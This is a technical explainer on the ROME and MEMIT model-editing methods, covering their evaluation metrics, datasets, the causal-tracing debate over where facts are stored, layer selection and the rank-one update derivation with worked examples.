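# ROME and MEMIT: writing facts into transformer weights, and why the methods fail on long passages

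## Facts, edits and how success is scored

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) are methods for changing what a language model states about a subject by altering some of its weights, the numbers set during training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) introduced ROME, which writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) extended it to thousands of facts at once. Each method selects matrices in the model's middle layers that are thought to hold factual knowledge, computes a small change to them and adds it, without an ordinary training run. Researchers call this approach locate-and-edit, and the wider field knowledge editing. Both methods work well for short facts, such as which city a building is in, but much less well when the new knowledge is a paragraph.

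### How a language model completes a factual prompt

Language models are trained on a single task, predicting the next token (a word or sub-word unit) of a text (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a model that has learned the fact gives "Seattle" the highest probability. Meng and colleagues open the ROME paper with a near-identical prompt, which GPT completes correctly. Their main test model was GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

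The computation starts by turning each token of the prompt into a vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. The vector that a token has at a given layer is its hidden state. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, which is how "of" at the end of the prompt comes to carry anything about the Space Needle. The MLP layer processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

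$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the MLP layer adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which all layers communicate. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Because the layers only add to the sum, a vector that a middle MLP layer adds remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Changing a single matrix can therefore alter the final answer.

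Information in a GPT-type model also flows in one direction along the text. A token's hidden state depends on that token and on the tokens before it, never on those after it. At the end of "Space Needle" the model has the complete name, but the words "is in the city of" have not yet had any influence. ROME and MEMIT make their edit at this position, the last subject token. What they change there is the second of the two matrices that make up an MLP layer. The vector that enters this matrix is the key, and the vector that leaves it is the value. Meng and colleagues read the key as standing for the subject and the value as what the model recalls about it. (Attention has its own keys and values, which are unrelated.)

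### Triples and edit requests

Both methods require a fact to be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt, and the model counts as having the fact if it completes the prompt with the object. An edit request keeps the subject and relation but supplies a new object. One of the ROME paper's examples, used throughout, changes the physicist Pierre Curie's field so that the model completes "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine".

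MEMIT takes a list of such requests, provided that no two assign different objects to the same subject and relation. Triples also have a direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as separate associations. Meng and colleagues note in the MEMIT paper that an editor must process each one. They also exclude mathematical, procedural and temporal knowledge from the scheme.

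Editing a model in this way is useful because facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive. As a demonstration, Meng and colleagues wrote the results of the United States elections of November 8, 2022 as triples such as (senator, elected from, state) and used MEMIT to insert them into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The edited model favoured the new answer on every prompt used for the edits and on 94% of rewordings.

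ROME had a more scientific purpose. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing, which damages and then restores parts of a model's computation, to argue that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject. They tested that claim by editing. If a matrix holds a fact, rewriting the matrix should change that fact wherever it comes up and leave other facts alone. They describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store facts and say they do not intend it for large-scale practical use.

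### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

A model can repeat a new sentence without changing its answers to related questions. On the ROME project page, Meng, Bau and colleagues distinguish between saying a fact and knowing it, and they propose measuring the difference. Their example is an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. If the edit works, the model should give directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower, and it should not move other tourist attractions there.

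Edits are usually tested for efficacy, generalization and specificity. Here the original object $o^c$ is "physics" and the new object $o^*$ is "medicine". In the ROME paper's main tests, an edit counts as effective if $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ after the prompt used for the edit, "Pierre Curie's area of work is". Generalization applies the same comparison to rewordings of that prompt. Specificity, which many later papers call locality, is tested on subjects that the edit should not affect. Robert Millikan was also a physicist, so prompts about him should still give $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$.

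The texts that edited versions of GPT-2 XL wrote about the two men show how an edit can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. After a constrained form of fine-tuning, the model continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie" with the discovery of radium and radon, so the edit had not carried over to that wording. With two other editors, KE and MEND, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist. With ROME, it described Curie as a physician under several wordings and still placed Millikan in astronomy. The model had made that error about Millikan before the edit, but an edit about Curie should leave it unchanged.

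These scores compare the probabilities of only two candidate objects, so an edit can pass the efficacy test while some third word remains the most probable continuation. Similarly, an edit that made the model name chemistry as Millikan's field would pass the specificity test as long as "physics" remained more probable than "medicine". The scores also don't measure what else the model writes. For example, the ROME-edited model credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, which is false and was not part of the requested edit. Meng and colleagues list such guessing among the method's limitations. Alongside each success rate, they also report the average size of the probability gap. They measure generated text for repetitiveness and for similarity to Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property.

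To get a single number they take the harmonic mean of the three success rates:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS}$$

where $ES$, $PS$ and $NS$ are the scores for efficacy, paraphrases (generalization) and neighbours (specificity). The harmonic mean stays low if any one of the three is low. A version of MEND trained for this task reached 100% on efficacy and 97.0% on paraphrases, but only 5.5% on neighbours, because it gave the new answer almost everywhere. An ordinary average would put it at 67.5. Its harmonic mean is 14.9, below the 30.5 of GPT-2 XL with no edit at all.

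### zsRE and CounterFact

Most of the figures in this literature come from two datasets. Zero-Shot Relation Extraction (zsRE) is a question-answering set from 2017, later adapted for editing, whose edits state true facts. Meng and colleagues built the other, CounterFact, for the ROME paper and made its edits deliberately false. Earlier tests had often used edits that the model already rated as likely, which made editing look easier than it is. A false statement that starts with a low probability is harder to insert, and a model that produces it after the edit is unlikely to have learned it from its training data.

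| | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the edit | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | The headquarters of Gazi University is in |
| New answer | 1958 (true) | Glasgow (false; in fact Ankara) |
| Rewording | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | Gazi University is headquartered in |
| Should stay the same | When did the wave hill walk off end (16 August 1975) | The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in (Ankara) |

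CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the relation and the original object. For Gazi University, the neighbours are other organizations based in Ankara. The subjects and objects come from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

The most important difference is in the last row of the table. In zsRE, the fact that should stay the same is chosen at random, so in the table's example the end of an Australian strike is unrelated to a Swiss tank. Meng and colleagues found that this test is barely sensitive to damage. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly, and after editing with seven different methods it answered between 23.2% and 24.9%. The same kinds of editor scored very differently on CounterFact, where the unedited model preferred the right object for 78.1% of neighbour prompts,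 but plain fine-tuning lowered this to 40.4% and MEND to 37.9%. According to Meng and colleagues, an edit spills over mainly onto subjects whose internal vectors resemble that of the edited subject, and a random question is almost never about one of those. The zsRE test does detect severe damage. When they made 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J one after another, accuracy on the unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

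Later work has run into the same problem with other tests. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that most edited versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct look much like the unedited model on questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU, whereas purpose-built locality questions separate the methods. Both older datasets remain in use, and scores on them still differ widely. After 3,000 edits to the same Llama model, the editor in *KLOD* (2026) had a locality score of 86.47 on zsRE and 44.75 on CounterFact. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the datasets, but a specificity score is hard to interpret without knowing which subjects the testers asked about.

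The scoring rules also vary, so efficacy percentages computed under different rules are not directly comparable. On zsRE, Meng and colleagues required the correct answer to be the model's most probable output, which is stricter than requiring it to be more probable than one alternative. *ALOE* (2026) scores efficacy and generalization by exact match, and locality by whether the edited model generates the same text as before on prompts outside the edit.

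CounterFact also rarely tests whether an editor can store several facts about the same person or place, which matters for longer texts. According to *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025), it has on average 1.1 records per subject and never more than four.

### From a triple to a passage

Locate-and-edit methods compete with other ways of giving a model new knowledge. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new material. A learned editor such as MEND is a second network trained in advance to convert the training signal from an example into a weight change for the main model. In-context editing puts the new text in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. It accepts free text as easily as a short statement, while ROME and MEMIT require a triple.

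Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *AKEW* that new knowledge seldom comes as triples and mostly appears in news articles, academic publications and Wikipedia pages. One of their examples is the update (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak), which was correct when they collected their data in 2023. Their benchmark also presents this update as a short biography of Sunak, which gives his birth date and nationality as well as his office.

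From here on, a "passage" is free text of about a paragraph that holds several linked facts. *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces UnKEBench, a benchmark of 1,000 counterfactual passages. One describes George Rankin's more than ten years in politics, two terms on a city council, recent election as state representative, and campaigning for environmental protection and social justice. It concludes that he is a political figure. As a triple, that conclusion would be (George Rankin, occupation, political figure), and an editor would have to make two words more probable. In UnKEBench, the edit prompt is "What is George Rankin's occupation?" and the target is the entire paragraph, about 85 words. The edited model should also answer separate questions about how long Rankin has been in politics, which offices he has held and which causes he supports. Over 90% of the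 benchmark's texts mention more than five entities.

When the target is a paragraph, there is no single rival word to compare it with, so testers measure how closely the model's answer matches the passage, or ask it smaller questions about the passage one by one. The score also depends on whether the model continues from its own earlier words or is given the correct ones at each step, which is called teacher forcing.

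## Locating a fact: causal tracing and the dispute over what it shows

A short prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" produces about 300 hidden states in GPT-2 XL, one for each token at each of the 48 layers. To edit the fact, a researcher must first choose a token and a layer. Meng and colleagues based that choice on causal tracing, which estimates how much each hidden state contributes to the correct answer. Most later tests support their choice of token, but researchers dispute the choice of layer and whether a successful edit at some layer shows that the model had stored the fact there.

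### The clean, corrupted and restored runs

Causal tracing runs the same prompt through the model three times. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save every hidden state along with the probability of the correct object, "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the researchers obscure the subject by adding random Gaussian noise to the vectors of its tokens (their embeddings) before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings. They add no noise to the words "is in downtown", but much of the information about which building the sentence concerns is lost, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.

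The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one token and one layer, the researchers replace the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run, then let the rest of the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried information the model needed for its answer. Repeating the run for every token and layer maps where such information is located.

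The results come down to two differences in probability:

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o] \qquad\qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

$P[o]$ is the probability of the correct object in the clean run, and $P_*[o]$ is its probability in the corrupted run. The remaining term is the probability when the subject is still noisy but the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$ is restored to its clean value. The total effect (TE) is how far the noise lowers the probability, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much the probability recovers when a single hidden state is restored. The noise has to be strong, because when Meng and colleagues reduced it to one standard deviation, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little to measure what a restored state contributed.

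### What the traces of GPT-2 XL showed

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring hidden states helped mainly in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the answer is computed from those states, and in the middle layers at the last subject token. The average indirect effect at that token peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, so restoring one vector recovered nearly half of the lost probability.

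They then restored only the MLP or the attention contribution to the hidden state. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the average indirect effect reached 6.6 points for MLP outputs and only 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect. The MLP figure describes a band of ten layers, so it cannot be used to locate a fact in a single layer.

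The researchers also tested whether a restored hidden state depends on later MLP layers to influence the answer. They restored a clean state at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run, so the restoration could not change them. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the MLP layers in between had already added what the model needed for the answer. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

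Some facts depart from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word, "Windows", and recall of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters did not depend on the word "Electric". Attention also played a larger part in the first layers of GPT-J and of GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, than in GPT-2 XL. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last subject token. It also argues that the original severing test does not suppress attention enough. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also found an early attention contribution in Qwen2.5-7B, but it was smaller than that of the MLP layers.

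The importance of the last subject token does not seem to be an artefact of the noise. Gaussian noise can put a model into states that ordinary text would never produce. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) therefore corrupted prompts by replacing the subject, for example Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about the sport he played. Across 400 facts, they found the same two regions in Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent model that has neither attention nor MLP layers. Park and Jo traced two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They checked the traces by switching off MLP outputs and by measuring how sensitive the answer was to those outputs. Both methods ranked the layers much as tracing did, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98.

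### The storage hypothesis and the first editing test

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT models store factual associations in the middle MLP layers and recall them at the last subject token. In their account, the values from these layers add up in the hidden state, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these MLP layers could store any fact equally well, citing evidence that changing the order of transformer layers has little effect on behaviour.

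Tracing measures hidden states, but this hypothesis is about weights. To connect the two, Meng and colleagues made ROME edits at many combinations of token and layer in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalization was highest at layer 18, close to the peak found by tracing. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

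Later experiments support editing at the last subject token. When Deng and colleagues moved the edit from there to the last token of the question, ROME's accuracy on the KEBench test set fell from 77.9% to 44.1% and MEMIT's from 74.8% to 37.6%. In both of the main diffusion models Park and Jo tested, edits also worked best at the last subject token, even though those models can use the words that follow it.

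### Testing the layer fact by fact

The match between layers 15 and 18 is between averages, so it leaves open whether tracing a particular fact helps to choose which layer to edit for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many of the facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Some were strongest in layers 1 to 3, for example, and others in layers 16 to 20.

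For each fact they ran ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and compared the result with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured success with a rewrite score, the gain in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

If facts are easiest to change where the tracing effect is strongest, rewrite scores should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

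One weakness of this test is that ROME's edits almost always succeeded. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation within a layer for any measure to predict. However, they reached the same conclusion when they used generalization and specificity scores, the zsRE dataset, GPT-2 XL, or a form of tracing that sets hidden states to zero.

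They also tried to restore the connection by changing the editing task. With ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, they erased facts, strengthened facts the model already had, and changed answers back to what the model had produced under noise. In another task, Fact Forcing, they trained the model to give the correct answer even when the subject was noisy, as it is during tracing. Fact Forcing with fine-tuning showed the clearest relationship, but adding tracing results to the choice of layer still explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success. Editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact remained the better choice.

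### Why edits work where the trace is weak

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Since all layers add to one running sum, a large enough addition at one layer could outweigh the rest. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits this explanation. They converted GPT-2 XL's hidden state after each layer into a ranking of words for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the old fact where it was stored, the new answer would probably have emerged at a similar depth.

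Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a more systematic example, although it concerns truthfulness and attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. They started from a method that picks 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B as the location of truthfulness. Simple interventions worked far better at those heads than at random ones. When they optimized the intervention for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected set, and both came close to fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Five of 24 single heads chosen at random were just as effective. ROME also optimizes the vector it writes, and if an optimizer can find a working edit in many places, its success gives little evidence about where the model kept the original information.

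Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact, and editing shows where an intervention can change the model's answer, so both sets of measurements can be correct. But this reading weakens the argument for the storage hypothesis, because a successful ROME edit no longer confirms that the fact was stored in the edited matrix.

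The conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable could also reconcile the findings. If any middle layer could store a fact, editing one should work even when the model used another. Hase and colleagues consider a similar idea but find it surprising, because arbitrarily swapping layers greatly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from earlier work. The conjecture also covers only middle layers, but ROME changed answers in GPT-J when it edited layer 1 or layer 25.

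It is also possible that facts have a useful location and tracing is poor at finding it. According to *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), edits guided by causal tracing mostly change components that extract an answer from the hidden state and change fewer of those that look the fact up, which makes the edits less robust. Tracing may also be too unstable to apply to single facts. Benz and colleagues traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few examples, with no statistical test, but measurement error of that size would hide any relationship between location and editing success.

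### Does a flat curve show that knowledge is spread out?

Deng and colleagues went further, concluding from an experiment with MEMIT that knowledge must be distributed across the network. They edited five adjacent layers at a time and moved the starting layer through the model, using both CounterFact triples and passages from UnKEBench. The starting layer hardly affected the success rate for triples or BERTScore, which measures how close the model's answer is in meaning to the target passage. They reason that if early MLP layers held the knowledge, editing those layers should have worked better. The argument is part of their case for UnKE, an editor that changes a whole transformer layer instead of one MLP matrix.

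The experiment undermines the inference that a fact is stored wherever an edit works, but it does not establish that storage is distributed. The curve would be flat if every layer held part of the fact, but it would also be flat if the model kept the whole fact in layer 5 and MEMIT could override it from any depth. The passages are an even weaker test. They are counterfactual, so the model had no stored copy of them to locate, and the curve shows only how well MEMIT can write new text at each depth.

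The original traces give better evidence that a fact is spread across layers to some extent. Restoring one MLP output did almost nothing, while restoring ten had a clear effect. This suggests that several neighbouring layers contribute, which is a narrower claim than that the fact is stored throughout the network.

### Choosing a layer in 2026

Causal tracing remains a common way to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) traces 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six models and edits the six adjacent layers with the largest combined indirect effect. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of severing the MLP layers and severing attention differ most. Both rely on averages, which can point to a good region even if single traces are uninformative. How well this works depends on the model. In the diffusion model LLaDA, Park and Jo found a rank correlation of 0.98 across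 layers between average tracing scores and editing success. The two diverged in Dream, another diffusion model, and Park and Jo chose which of its layers to edit by trying them out.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) measured how much editing could improve if the layer were chosen separately for each fact. Using R-ROME, a more stable variant of ROME, the researchers tried each edit at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best fixed layer for the whole dataset, which they call a golden layer. On CounterFact, choosing per fact gave 100% efficacy in all three models, and the golden layer gave 98.7%, 99.95% and 100%. Even a perfect method of locating individual facts could therefore add at most 1.3 points on CounterFact. These scores count matching tokens under teacher forcing. The gap was larger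 on WikiBio, which has longer texts. Choosing per fact gave 89.0% in GPT-2 XL and 93.0% in Gemma3-12B, while the golden layer gave 82.6% and 85.4%.

The best fixed layer depended more on the model than on the data. In GPT-2 XL it lay between layers 15 and 19 on all five datasets, close to where Meng and colleagues had placed the traced peak. To find such layers without trying them all, Datta and colleagues use gradients, which give the direction in which a change to the weights would most increase the model's error on an answer. For a sample of edits they calculate:

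$$L^* = \arg\max_L \sum_i g_{L,i}^{\top}\, g'_{L,i}$$

Here $g_{L,i}$ is the gradient at layer $L$ for the old answer to question $i$, and $g'_{L,i}$ is the gradient for the new answer. The product is large when both answers are sensitive to that layer's weights and the two gradients point in similar directions. The calculation ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than a search through every layer. On zsRE, layers chosen this way had the best overall scores, which combine efficacy, generalization, specificity and performance on related questions:

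| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

The layer chosen by tracing outperformed randomly chosen layers in all three models, although the random baseline averages only three layers. On generalization, however, random layers did better in Gemma3-12B, scoring 76.9% compared with 70.4% for the traced layer.

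Datta and colleagues also edited UnKEBench passages, and the choice of layer mattered more there than it did for MEMIT, whose curve was flat. Across three methods of choosing a layer, BERTScore ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 in LLaMA2-7B and from 0.65 to 0.75 in Gemma3-12B. The difference from MEMIT may be partly because R-ROME changes one layer and MEMIT changed five. No selection method was best in every model. Datta and colleagues' own gradient method had the highest overall score in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B but the lowest in Gemma3-12B, where an older method that uses only the new answer's gradient scored highest.

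## Writing one fact: ROME's rank-one update

In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues make each ROME edit at layer 18, at the last token of the subject. The edit needs a key that represents the subject and a value that makes the rest of the model give the new answer. ROME then changes the layer's second matrix so that this key produces this value. This last step is a linear algebra problem with an exact solution, and it explains much of ROME's strengths and weaknesses.

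### The second MLP matrix as a memory

The first matrix of an MLP layer expands the hidden state (from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL). A nonlinear function then turns the result into the key. The second matrix, $W$, converts the key into a value of 1,600 numbers.

Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea that Kohonen and Anderson both published in 1972. A memory of this kind keeps many pairs of keys and values in one matrix, and multiplying the matrix by a key retrieves the matching value. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values are the columns of $V$, then

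$$WK \approx V$$

The equality is only approximate because the matrix can store a limited number of key-value pairs exactly. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the ideal case, in which all keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Then $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ retrieves every value without error, because multiplying by one key cancels the terms for all the others. But a 6,400-dimensional space can contain at most 6,400 mutually perpendicular keys. If there are more, some must overlap, and $W$ can only be chosen to keep the total squared error small.

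Bau and colleagues edited image generators by changing one stored rule at a time, for example to make a model draw hats on horses. ROME applies their update to language models. The method isn't specific to transformers, and Sharma and colleagues used it on several matrices in Mamba.

### Deriving the update

Suppose that $k_*$ is the key for the subject and $v_*$ is the value it should now produce. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves a constrained least-squares problem:

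$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The constraint requires the new pair to be stored exactly. The part to be minimized is the error on all the old pairs.

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best memory for the old pairs, in which case it satisfies the standard equation for least squares, $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. To add the constraint they use a Lagrange multiplier, a vector $\Lambda$ with one entry for each entry of the value:

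$$L(\hat{W}, \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ is zero, which gives

$$\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ removes $V$. With $C = KK^\top$, what remains is $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and multiplying by the inverse of $C$ gives the update:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top \qquad\qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

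Substituting the new matrix into the constraint gives $\Lambda$. Its numerator is the difference between the value the model should produce for $k_*$ and the value it produces now. Its denominator is a number that scales the update so that the output for $k_*$ changes by exactly this difference. The vector $C^{-1}k_*$ determines which keys the update affects. Bau and colleagues point out that this vector depends on $k_*$ and the general statistics of keys, and that the new value enters only through $\Lambda$. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so every row is a multiple of that row vector. The matrix therefore has rank one, which gives the method its name.

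Nobody knows exactly which pairs training stored in $W$, and the assumption that $W$ is optimal for them is hard to check. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) derive the same formula without knowing the pairs or making that assumption. They look for a matrix that sends $k_*$ to $v_*$ while changing the layer's current outputs as little as possible on a sample of keys.

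### How C protects common keys

The update also changes what $W$ returns for other keys. For any key $k$, the change is

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The update moves the layer's output for every key along the same line, by a fraction of the gap between the edited subject's original output and its target value. The fraction is 1 for the edited subject's key and should be close to 0 for all other keys.

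Because $C$ is a sum of $kk^\top$ over many keys, it is large in directions that ordinary text uses often. Its inverse is small in those directions, so the update mostly avoids them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an equivalent description. If keys follow a normal distribution with these statistics, ROME's update adds the least variance to the layer's output of all the changes that send $k_*$ to $v_*$.

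A case with two dimensions shows the effect. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

$C$ has this form if the layer has received the key $(1, 0)$ once and the key $(0, 1)$ four times, so $(0, 1)$ is the common direction. The calculation runs as follows:

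- $C^{-1}k_* = (1,\ 0.25)$
- the gap is $v_* - Wk_* = (2, 0) - (1, 1) = (1, -1)$
- the denominator is $1 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.25$
- $\Lambda = (1, -1)/1.25 = (0.8,\ -0.8)$

The new matrix is therefore

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.8 & 0.2\\ -0.8 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the updated matrix by $k_*$ gives $(1.8 + 0.2,\ -0.8 + 0.8) = (2, 0)$, as required. The update moves the output for the rare key $(1, 0)$ by $(0.8, -0.8)$ and the output for the common key $(0, 1)$ by $(0.2, -0.2)$, a quarter as far.

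If the formula used the identity matrix in place of $C$, both outputs would move by $(0.5, -0.5)$. The rare key's output would move less than it does with $C$, but the total squared error over the five stored keys would rise from 1.6 to 2.5.

Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ for GPT-2 XL by running randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model and recording the key at every token, not just those in subjects' names, until they had 100,000 keys. They did this once per layer and reused the estimate for every edit to that layer. In GPT-2 XL, $C$ has an inverse only if the sample contains at least 6,400 linearly independent keys.

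The original version of MEMIT estimates $C$ from about 44 million keys per layer, which takes around six hours per layer for GPT-J on one GPU. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that less than 0.3% of that is enough for ROME, MEMIT and a related method. In GPT-2 XL, about 12,800 keys gave nearly the same CounterFact scores as the full sample, although Llama-2 7B needed a larger multiple of the minimum. They did not test whether a smaller sample does more damage to a model's general abilities. The keys still usually come from Wikipedia text. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), for example, uses a $C$ estimated from about 400,000 tokens of English Wikipedia for its ROME edits.

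### Choosing the key

The key at the last subject token varies with the words before it. "Pierre Curie" at the start of a text and "Pierre Curie" after a sentence about chemistry produce somewhat different vectors. ROME therefore uses an average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j$ is a short prefix of random text that the model generated, and $k(\cdot)$ is the key at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues give $N$ as 50 in the main text of their paper and 20 in its appendix. Without prefixes, the overall CounterFact score in GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Using more or longer prefixes made almost no difference.

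Words after the name don't affect the key, so the key is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about Curie's field or her birthplace. The key identifies only the subject, and the value has to supply the rest of the fact.

Random prefixes don't cover other ways of naming the same subject. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ROME on Llama-2 7B, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer became the most probable one. Every edit succeeded with the original name, but only 61% did with a rephrased name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". Success was 90% with a long unrelated text in front of the prompt, and 13% with the tokens of the name shuffled. A shuffled name is arguably no longer the same subject, so the 13% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. The paper measured similarity between keys with the product $k^\top C^{-1}k_*$, which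 also determines how far each key moves. For most rephrased names, this product was less than 0.4 of its value for the original name.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, attribute part of this fragility to $C$. Its inverse is large in rare directions, so a small difference between two keys in one of those directions can produce a large difference in output. In the worked example, a shift in the key along $(1, 0)$ changes the update's contribution four times as much as an equal shift along $(0, 1)$. Liu and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using MEMIT-style edits that wrote several facts about one subject together. Rephrasing the original statement as a question or an instruction hardly changed the key (cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92), but it moved the edit's output by 26.1 units on average. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced that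 shift to 17.4 units.

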